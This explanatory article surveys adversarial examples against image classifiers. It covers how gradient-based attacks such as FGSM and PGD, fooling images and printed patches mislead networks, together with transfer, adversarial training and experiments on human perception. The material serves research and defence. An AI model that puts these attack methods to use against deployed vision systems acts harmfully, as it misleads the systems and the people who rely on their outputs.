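# Why humans resist adversarial examples that fool image classifiers

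## How small changes to an image fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a lion by amounts too small for most people to notice. A neural network that labelled the original correctly then labels the altered version a library, although people still see a lion.

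Researchers have studied the effect in image-recognising networks since 2013, partly because an attacker could exploit it and partly because it bears on how machine vision differs from human vision. If a network and a person agree on ordinary photographs but disagree on a slightly altered one, they are probably not using the same evidence. Some explanations attribute the difference to image patterns that networks use and people ignore, others to the geometry of the space of possible images, and others to the eye and brain. Another proposal is that people accept that a concept is present only when its features appear together. The effect is not limited to early networks, as the title of a recent theoretical paper indicates: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

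### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A common input size for a classifier is 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Programmers usually scale each value to lie between 0 and 1. Most image files store each value in 8 bits, so neighbouring shades differ by 1/255, or about 0.004, on this scale.

The classifier turns this list of numbers into a much shorter list of scores, one for each label it can give. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a deep neural network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that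 replaces negative sums with zero. The first layer of units takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the scores. A final formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. People call the largest of these the network's "confidence", but a network with 99% confidence is not necessarily right 99% of the time.

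During training, a program feeds the network labelled photographs, computes a loss (a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. AlexNet, the network that made this method famous in 2012, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. When tested on 50,000 new photographs, none of its five best guesses was correct 16.4% of the time. Wichmann and Geirhos put the figure for the best later networks below 1%.

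The network learns features, which are properties of an image that a person or a network can use as evidence for a label, such as striped fur, a round outline, or a faint texture that nobody has a word for. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) defines a feature as a function that takes an image and returns a number, and counts it as useful if that number correlates with the correct label. By this definition, a feature can be useful even if a person couldn't see it, and a small perturbation can reverse some useful features. Inside a network, a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, and a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition). The class score is a weighted sum over the last layer.

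### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list with one small change for each pixel value. In the definition that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) use in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the new image x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if

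‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

That is an untargeted attack, where any change of label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the second condition becomes f(x′) = t, where t is a label the attacker chose beforehand. Both versions assume that the classifier labeled the original image correctly and that the correct label is still y after the change. Borji (2022) states this last condition explicitly in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, using an "oracle" that supplies the true label of both images. Without this condition, an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog and count the label "dog" as a mistake.

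The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and the subscript p identifies the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the size of the largest single change. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of 1.52. Switching just two values from 0 to 1 gives a slightly smaller L2 norm, 1.41, but an L∞ norm of 1. Readers therefore need to know the norm to interpret a budget. One common choice is an L∞ budget of 8/255, which some papers write as ε = 8.

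Norms are a poor proxy for what people can see. Borji points out that a slight rotation, which a person barely notices, changes an image a lot by any of these norms, while erasing a few important edges changes it only a little. A small L∞ budget also doesn't guarantee an invisible change. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacked images, reports that a learned measure of distortion rises from 0.09 to 0.24 to 0.40 as the budget grows from 8/255 to 16/255 to 32/255, and it avoids calling any of these changes "imperceptible".

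The perturbed images described so far start from a real photograph. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, distinguish them from fooling images, which are patterns that show people no object but that a model confidently labels as one. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such patterns by simulated evolution. Their program randomly mutated a population of images and kept whichever version a network scored highest for each class. It took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that a handwritten-digit network classified with 99.99% confidence. Evolving individual pixels worked less well for ImageNet classes. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was about 22%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. A second method, which favours regular patterns, raised the median to 88%.

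Many of the regular patterns share some features with the object they are classified as. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the evolutionary algorithm had to produce only features that distinguish a class from the others, not all the features of a typical member.

Random noise can fool a classifier even without evolution. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier. It gave some digit a probability above one half for 98% of them, with an average confidence of 93%. A fooling image has no original, so it has no δ or ε and doesn't meet the formal definition above. It does meet the broader definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake.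 Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt that broader definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, after noting that the literature has no consistent one.

Another kind of attack uses a visible patch, which changes one region of the scene by any amount and leaves the rest alone. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, which a standard network labelled "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker beside it, the network labelled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles so that it would work almost anywhere. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well. They argue that because training attaches one label to each photograph, the network learns to label the most salient item, and the optimised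 patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

### Following the gradient

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and work on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to construct these attacks using gradient methods. One was Biggio and colleagues. The other was Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would give an image a label of their choosing while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This led AlexNet to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

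Szegedy and colleagues also compared their perturbations with random noise. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, left 51% of the answers correct. The direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size.

Training computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjusts the weights, but not the images, to reduce the loss. Carrying the same calculation one step further back, to the input, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the pixels in the direction that increases the loss.

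Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one step can be enough. Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM, computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the list of its slopes with respect to the pixel values. Only the sign of each slope matters, because an L∞ budget lets every value move by ε regardless of the others, and the best use of that freedom is to move each one the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss. With a step about as large as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, they changed a network's label for a photograph of a panda.

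The gradient is reliable only near the current image, however, so a single large step can land where it no longer holds. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one. The version in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, starts from a random point within the budget. After each signed step, it moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. For a handful of images, they restarted the search 100,000 times and kept arriving at nearly the same loss. This suggests that PGD comes close to the worst that a gradient-following attacker can do, though it does not rule out rarer, worse points that the search never reaches.

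### Why so small a change is enough

A toy model shows where the leverage comes from. Suppose a classifier computes a single score by multiplying each of the 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results, and suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each value by 1/255, one shade. Where the weight is positive he raises the value, and where it is negative he lowers it. Each change adds 0.01/255 to the score, about 0.00004, which is nothing. But all of them push the same way, and the total is

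150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the model converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic curve, raising the score by 5.9 can raise the label's probability from 5% to 95%.

Now choose the signs at random. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of inputs, here 388:

388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The same 5% would become about 5.1%. The two perturbed images are the same distance from the original in both the L2 and L∞ norms.

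Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the aligned change moves the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs, m is the average size of a weight and ε is the most any input can change. If the weights keep their size, the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the limit on each change stays the same. On a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, the same attack would shift the score by only 0.12.

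Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the linear explanation to hold, since designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. They took the success of FGSM as support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by tracking how a network's output changes along a straight line between images. The original and the attacked image fell in different linear pieces, and the output was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The linear explanation is therefore not literally true, but the effects of small pixel changes can still add up as long as most of the slopes keep their sign over a very short distance.

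The arithmetic also doesn't explain why humans resist these changes. Human vision draws on an enormous number of receptors too, so a large number of inputs cannot alone explain why people and networks differ. Nor does the arithmetic explain why a network's weights should point in directions that people ignore.

### Access, transfer and robust accuracy

FGSM and PGD use the model's gradient, so the attacker needs its weights. NIST calls this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and read the model's outputs. Fewer than a thousand queries are often enough to estimate a useful direction in which to change the image. Alternatively, the attacker can build the image using their own model and hope it also fools the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer.

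Szegedy and colleagues measured how well perturbations transfer between networks by splitting a set of handwritten digits into two halves and training networks on each. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half raised the error of a similar network trained on the other half to only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from roughly 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by the similarity of what different models learn from the same task. Reliance on transfer complicates comparisons with people. Nobody can compute a gradient through a living visual system, so people have mostly been tested on images made to fool other systems, whereas networks are tested on images made specifically to fool them.

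The standard defence, adversarial training, consists of training a model on attacked images that carry their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights θ the average of: max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget.

The inner part is the attack, which produces the altered images, and the outer part trains the classifier on them in the ordinary way. Random noise cannot replace the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on FGSM images cut a digit classifier's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but training with random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 90%.

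Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a budget. It depends heavily on which attacks were tried, as the results of Mądry and colleagues for one adversarially trained network show. They tested the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Images still labelled correctly |
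|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, full access | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, full access | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, full access | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

The network's robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, since a better attack could lower the figure. Someone who ran only the last test would wrongly conclude that the network was nearly immune. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke, including thirteen broken in a single study. Many evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The defence also lowers accuracy on unattacked images, where the same kind of network reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Later networks do better than these 2017 figures.

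### What it means for a person to resist

The claim that people resist adversarial images can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A person can still correctly label a perturbed image of a lion as a lion. We can compare this directly with a classifier's performance, because the person and the network are given the same image and asked the same question.

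A person resists a fooling image by seeing no object in it. Comparing people with classifiers on these images is less fair than it looks, because people can answer "nothing" unless the experimenter makes them choose from a list, while an ordinary classifier always has to choose from one. Its softmax divides 100% among the labels it has.

Finally, a person can notice that something is wrong with the picture. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports a test of this using pairs of images in which one, both or neither had been perturbed. When the perturbation was small (ε = 1 on that study's scale), people detected it 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Redgrave and Czajka also found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but fairly often caught those of 4/255 and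 8/255.

People can label an altered image correctly whether or not they notice the alteration. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, remark that an observer may well see a perturbation and dismiss it as an imaging artifact. Brown and colleagues suspect that passers-by would take their sticker for art. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter; viewers can see the cropping but do not mind it. When perturbations are smallest, people still give the right label without detecting any attack, so vigilance cannot explain their resistance.

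## What people see in images made to fool classifiers

In experiments that test whether attacks on networks also work on people, the results depend heavily on how long participants look at the images and what question they have to answer.

### Brief exposures

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed their images to make transfer from networks to people more likely. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, because an image that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They also put a "retinal layer" in front of each network to blur the image more at points farther from the centre of gaze. The eye does roughly the same, so the attack could not rely on detail that a person's brain never receives.

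The 38 participants saw each image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns followed, to cut short further processing of the image. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect from altering the image can show up in the error rate. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a 0–255 scale, four times the common limit of 8. People could notice a perturbation of this size, but it was too small to change what they would call the object if they had time to look.

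A perturbation that large might cause errors simply by making the picture worse. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to its photograph, which kept the amount of noise the same but meant it no longer lined up with the image. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped attacks succeeded against those networks between 57% and 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the unflipped version, by between 4 and 9 percentage points according to Veerabadran and colleagues, who later republished the experiment.

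Another condition gave participants no correct answer. Someone in a cat-or-dog session might see an aeroplane that had been perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40. If the perturbation had no influence, people would choose its target half the time, but they chose it more often in all three pairs of categories. Poor image quality cannot explain this result, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was reliable when people answered quickly and disappeared in their slowest answers.

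Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fool people who are short of time but not people who have plenty. The evidence for the second claim was thin, consisting mainly of their own inspection of the images and an email survey of 13 people. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-or-dog task online with 50 people and no time limit, and found an error rate of 13.5% with the adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with the control. The 4.6-point gap is within the range found with brief exposures, though the comparison is rough because the participants and setting were different. The experimenters acknowledge that the perturbation may also have covered parts of the image that people need to tell cats from dogs.

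Brief exposure was also meant to make human vision more like a network that only passes signals forward, because it leaves little time for feedback within the brain. Recent work on ordinary recognition errors gives some reason to doubt that it does. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) considered whether people and networks find different images difficult only because feedback and memory influence people's final answers. They concluded that the differences arise early, so brief exposure may make people less accurate without making them much more like a network.

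### Unlimited time and a different question

Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. People simply name the object in the photograph under those conditions, so the experimenters instead showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, with different perturbations, and asked, for example, "Which image looks more cat-like?" The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and a person unaffected by them would score 50%.

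They ran this task in three forms, with just under 400 participants each:

- Both images came from a photograph of the target class, such as a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident. People favoured the first by 3 to 5 percentage points above chance.
- The photograph showed something else. One image carried a perturbation towards "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points.
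- The photograph again showed something else, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards, say, "truck". The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

Each form has a weakness that another lacks. In the first, people might prefer a sharper cat to a blurrier one. In the second, the unflipped perturbation distorted the image more visibly, although a control experiment indicated that people were not choosing on that basis. The third rules out any general preference for one of the images, because people's choices between the same two images changed with the question. However, the question is odd, and people asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may interpret the task in many ways.

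The bias grew with the budget but was reliable even at a budget of 2. At that budget, people in the third form chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, while a network that had played no part in making the images chose it on 85.3%. People would reach 52% if the perturbation determined their choice on one trial in 25 and they guessed on the rest. By the same arithmetic, it would have determined the network's choice on about 18 trials in 25. The effect on people was so weak that it was detectable only because the experiment collected around 37,000 choices.

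Preferring one perturbed image over another is also different from giving an image the wrong label. Someone naming the object in a perturbed photograph of an omelette can use the whole picture, and nearly all of it points to an omelette. When someone compares two perturbed versions of that photograph, only the perturbations differ, so a very slight preference is enough to settle the choice. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, they made relatively few errors even at a perturbation budget of 16. People can therefore be sensitive to a perturbation and still give the right label, and a study that only asked for labels would miss that sensitivity.

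Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a strong benefit from the retinal layer, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important. The type of network mattered more. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations with convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. When people compared the two kinds at a budget of 16, they chose the self-attention version as more like the target class about 60% of the time. Those perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of the edges (0.16). The researchers' explanation is that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. The results fit this explanation but don't show which regularities people use.

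### The dispute over fooling images

Fooling images are harder to interpret because they contain no object for people to identify correctly. Nguyen and colleagues described their static-like images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing any humans. Zhou and Firestone tested people on these and several other kinds of adversarial image, in eight online experiments with 200 participants each (400 in the last). In most of them, participants learned that a machine had labelled the image and tried to guess the label.

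Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants matched the machine more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant matched the machine. The table gives both figures.

| Images | Choice | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
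| 48 patterned fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| The same | Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| The same | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| The same | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| 8 static-like fooling images | Pick the image that fits a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| 100 perturbed digits | Nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
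| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 106 rendered 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last two columns give very different impressions, especially in the experiments with 48 labels. In those, participants who matched the machine on two of the 48 images counted as above chance, and so did half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 real participants in those two experiments matched the machine on half of the images. On average, the machine's label came ninth or tenth in the order of people's preferences.

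Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for *eLife*, which published the exchange. He argued that it would be false to call a diet completely ineffective if 95% of dieters lost some weight, even if nobody lost much. Similarly, he and Zhou had aimed only to refute the description "totally unrecognizable", which Nguyen had since agreed might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that some of the images are interpretable, but replied that Zhou and Firestone had claimed much more, including "surprisingly universal agreement" and "core visual features" shared by adversarial images and the objects that machines mistake them for.

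Both calculations are correct. Agreement of 10% where chance is 2% means the images give people some information about the machine's label, but people still usually choose something else.

Dujmović and colleagues argued that people match fooling images to a network's labels by making educated guesses from colour and other superficial features, helped by a short list of options. For example, a network labels one image of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", which may well be the best fit among random alternatives. So for ten of the fooling images, they chose alternatives that share the visible feature, in this case "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With four options, chance is 25%. The 100 people who had random alternatives agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, and the 100 who had the competing ones agreed 28.5% of the time.

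Firestone objected that Zhou and Firestone had already proposed the guessing explanation. They had noted that people might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob because bagels are that colour, and had shown that agreement falls when the alternative is the machine's own second choice. Firestone also thought the new test was close to circular, since human researchers had picked labels that looked right to them and then found that other humans liked those labels. This criticism is fair if the test is meant to measure how often people agree with machines in general, but it weakens the comparison Dujmović and colleagues were making less. The network gave its label with over 99% confidence when all 999 alternatives were available, including the competing ones, while the same features only let people narrow the answer to a group of objects.

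The choice of images matters as much as the choice of labels, so average agreement between people and the network depends on who selected the fooling images and how. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues had 100 people pick the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each of ten categories, then tested two new groups of 100 on the chosen images. Agreement with the network was far above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing, though the network was equally confident about both. Firestone pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had expected such a mixture. In their first experiment, people had tended to reject the machine's label for three of the 48 images, even when the alternative label was random.

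Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people agree more with networks about images that fool many networks, since those images should contain features that different systems have in common. They used 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. When people chose between that label and competing alternatives, they picked it less often than chance. Any two networks agreed on more than 90% of the images, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks.

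But people do not always guess when forced to choose. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 controversial stimuli, images to which two models confidently give different labels. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. An individual's choice matched the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time. (Each classifier's predictions matched people's choices about half the time, but the classifiers' average had to be 50% because every image paired two that disagreed.) People can thus give consistent answers to a two-way question about a strange image if it looks enough like one of the options. Their inconsistent answers to many fooling images are probably due more to the images than to the forced-choice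 format.

### What the eye can pick up

Dujmović and colleagues made images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until a network was over 99% confident of a chosen label. They then showed 200 people three of these images alongside five real photographs of the target class, and asked which of the three contained the object. People performed at chance, which was one in three, and no single image did reliably better. The static-like images that Zhou and Firestone used came from an evolutionary algorithm, and on close inspection some of those have a small object-like shape near the middle.

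Results like this may reveal little about how people recognise objects. Zhou and Firestone had argued that people cannot see some perturbations because the eye, unlike a computer, has no access to exact pixel values. In some well-known examples, the change is too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. A person unaffected by such a perturbation might have the same concept of a panda as the network but receive different input.

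Dujmović and colleagues gave two reasons why this cannot be the main explanation. The same algorithm produces both images that people can partly decipher and images that they can't, and it would be strange if networks relied on invisible detail only in the second case. Many attacks also use changes that anyone can see, such as a different colour or an unusual pose. Firestone accepted the argument for the patterned fooling images but not for the static-like ones. The experiment with gradient-made static cannot settle that point, because people could see the static but may not have been able to see the structure within it that the network used.

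Other evidence suggests that the eye does not block these signals entirely. In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, a perturbation of two pixel levels biased people's choices, so some of it must have got through. They also cite a brain-imaging study by Han and colleagues, in which early visual areas responded differently to adversarial perturbations and to random noise. The eye's limits may well explain why people resist the very smallest perturbations and some kinds of static, but they cannot explain why people resist a perturbation that demonstrably reaches the brain.

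### Responses in the brain and in a network

In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) compared brain activity with activity in the inner layers of AlexNet. They used 40 photographs and made two adversarial images for each: a perturbed version, which AlexNet puts in a wrong category, and a noise-like fooling image, which AlexNet puts in the same category as the photograph. Three volunteers, one of them an author of the study, looked at each image for two seconds in a brain scanner and judged whether it showed an animal.

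For each region of the brain, Zhang and colleagues measured how different the responses to each pair of photographs were and put the results in a 40-by-40 table. They made the same kind of table for the perturbed images and another for the fooling images, and correlated each with the table for the photographs. A high correlation means that the region's responses to the adversarial images differ from one another in much the same way as its responses to the originals do. The analysis did not compare brain cells with artificial units directly.

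In all five brain regions, from the first visual area of the cortex to an area that responds to whole objects, responses to the perturbed images matched responses to the photographs much better than responses to the fooling images did. The brain's responses thus fitted what people reported seeing, while AlexNet's responses fitted its labels much less well. AlexNet's match for perturbed images weakened from layer to layer and its match for fooling images grew, but the fooling images matched the photographs better only in the last of the eight layers, which produces the class probabilities.

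Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict brain activity from AlexNet's activity on ordinary photographs. These models also worked on the perturbed images in 113 of 120 cases but failed on the fooling images in 111. So AlexNet's inner layers still predicted the brain's response to a perturbed photograph reasonably well, even though AlexNet had mislabeled it.

The study is too small, and its measure too coarse, to show that the network represents the right object until the final step. A perturbed image is almost identical to its original, so a close match in early visual areas is nearly inevitable. A correlation over a whole layer can also stay high while the activity shifts slightly in the one direction that decides the label. Two seconds is long enough for feedback to affect the brain's responses, and AlexNet has no feedback.

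### Labelling, seeing no object, and noticing

People strongly resist these images in ordinary labelling. With time to look, they rarely change their answer at budgets up to 16, which are more than enough to change a network's. But they make extra errors at a budget of 32 and show small biases at much lower budgets, even though all these images were made to fool networks, not people.

The experiments are weaker evidence that people see objects in fooling images than their number suggests, because participants always had to choose something. Even the version that asked "What is this?" offered 48 labels and no way to answer "nothing". Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that their participants had truly recognised most of the images. They compare the experience to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog. People can say that it looks like a dog without believing that it is one. They can therefore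 agree with a machine's label without believing that the image shows that object.

People are much worse at noticing that someone has altered an image. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports tests of perturbations made to fool models that process images and text. Participants sorted 50 images, half of them perturbed, into "perturbed" and "clean". They caught 42% of the perturbed images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8, even though they knew what to look for. These figures overstate their ability if they also called many clean images perturbed.

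The budget is only a rough guide to what people notice. In a second test, ten people saw 40 images from four different attacks, all with a budget of 16, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% from each of the two least visible. Because they had to pick half the images, random picking would have given about 50% for each attack. Every image was perturbed, so the percentages can be used to rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people would detect them in everyday viewing.

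## Whether adversarial examples for humans exist

Adversarial images bias people slightly, but this does not settle whether some other image could fool a person as completely as these images fool networks. The answer depends partly on what counts as an adversarial example for a human.

### A definition as strict as the one for machines

Wichmann and Geirhos object that researchers have called many kinds of hard, ambiguous and illusory images "adversarial", and they propose applying the machine definition to people unchanged. Together with the usual condition that an attack must not alter the correct label, this gives four requirements:

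- People agree on the label of the original image.
- The change stays within a stated budget.
- People give the changed image a different label.
- The changed image still depicts what the original depicted.

Experimenters can check the first three directly, but the fourth is harder. Human judgment supplies the correct label for a network, so the network is wrong when it disagrees with people. When people are the targets, this rule cannot detect a mistake that they all share. If everyone calls the changed image a crocodile, its correct label by this rule is "crocodile", so the attacker has made a picture of a crocodile and nobody has misclassified it.

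No other standard of correctness works in general. One standard is how the image was made, so a photograph taken of bananas would count as showing bananas. But if someone painted a crocodile over that photograph, nobody would say that people who saw a crocodile were mistaken. Another standard is what people say when they have plenty of time. This can show that a hurried viewer was wrong, as in the brief-exposure experiments of Elsayed and colleagues, but it provides no check on an unhurried viewer. A ruler or a light meter can correct people about length or brightness, but no instrument measures whether a picture shows a dog.

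Wichmann and Geirhos rely on the budget instead. Their formal definition has no condition about what the image depicts, but they note that the change has to be small, because a large enough budget would let an attacker replace the bananas with a crocodile. If the change is too small to redraw anything, the fourth requirement is met automatically, and the dispute is then about how small the change must be.

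### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos chose an L∞ budget of 0.01, which lets each pixel value change by up to 1% of its range, or about two levels out of 255. Within that budget, they made ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, label a photograph of bananas "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile". Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of this size would make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile. They concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows. Their main reason for the conjecture is that people recognise objects largely by shape, and tiny changes to pixel values cannot move an object's outline very far.

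They also describe an experiment that would prove them wrong. People would look directly at the image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile", and the perturbation would have to make them choose "crocodile". Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest perturbations were small enough for this test, but they moved people's preferences between two images to only 52%.

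Stanislav Fort, who works on making image classifiers robust, holds a similar view. He thinks no small modification would make people mistake a cat for a rocket. In his view, researchers have failed to find such modifications because they do not exist in general, not because of bad luck.

The conjecture is stronger or weaker depending on which images it covers. At one point Wichmann and Geirhos deny only that a tiny change can turn any image into any other category, and they would be right if a single photograph of bananas resisted every attack. But they also present the conjecture as the claim that humans have no adversarial examples at all, which one image could refute. Some photographs presumably lie close to a border between categories. For example, a tiny change could make people see a distant animal as a dog rather than a wolf, although they probably would not have agreed on its label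 in the first place.

### The missing gradient

The opposing argument is that nobody has been able to search properly. It runs as follows:

1. Perturbations that fool a classifier are so rare among all possible perturbations that random search is unlikely to find them.
2. Attackers find them by following the classifier's gradient, or by estimating it from many queries.
3. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgment with respect to the pixels.
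4. The failure to find small perturbations that fool people is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

The first premise is well supported for networks, and we learn equally little about people from random noise. The second premise has exceptions, such as attacks that use evolutionary search, but these also need a great many answers from the classifier. That kind of search is poorly suited to people. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that human responses are partly random and depend on what the person saw before, whereas an ordinary network gives the same answer to the same image every time.

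Researchers have mostly tested people with adversarial examples made for neural networks. A system can withstand attacks transferred from other systems and still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it, as Mądry and colleagues' network was.

Attackers' lack of access to the brain's gradient is a reason to discount their failures to fool humans, but it is not evidence that perturbations capable of fooling humans exist. Some theorems do imply that any classifier, including human vision, has category borders near most images, given certain assumptions about how images are distributed. Fort rejects the missing-gradient argument outright because he expects that even full access to the brain would not reveal such a perturbation. The argument can be tested, because if the missing gradient is the obstacle, attacks should get stronger as the substitute network becomes a better model of the brain.

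Small adversarial changes to an image can alter neural responses in monkeys. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, by Guo and colleagues, reports recordings from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The researchers fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings and used its gradient to design the image changes that should affect each site most. They showed the altered images to the monkey, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated this over six days. With the changes limited to an L2 norm of 1, less than it takes to switch one pixel from black to white, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

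By then the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The attack used an imperfect model, so the neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher. A budget of about 2.5 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred.

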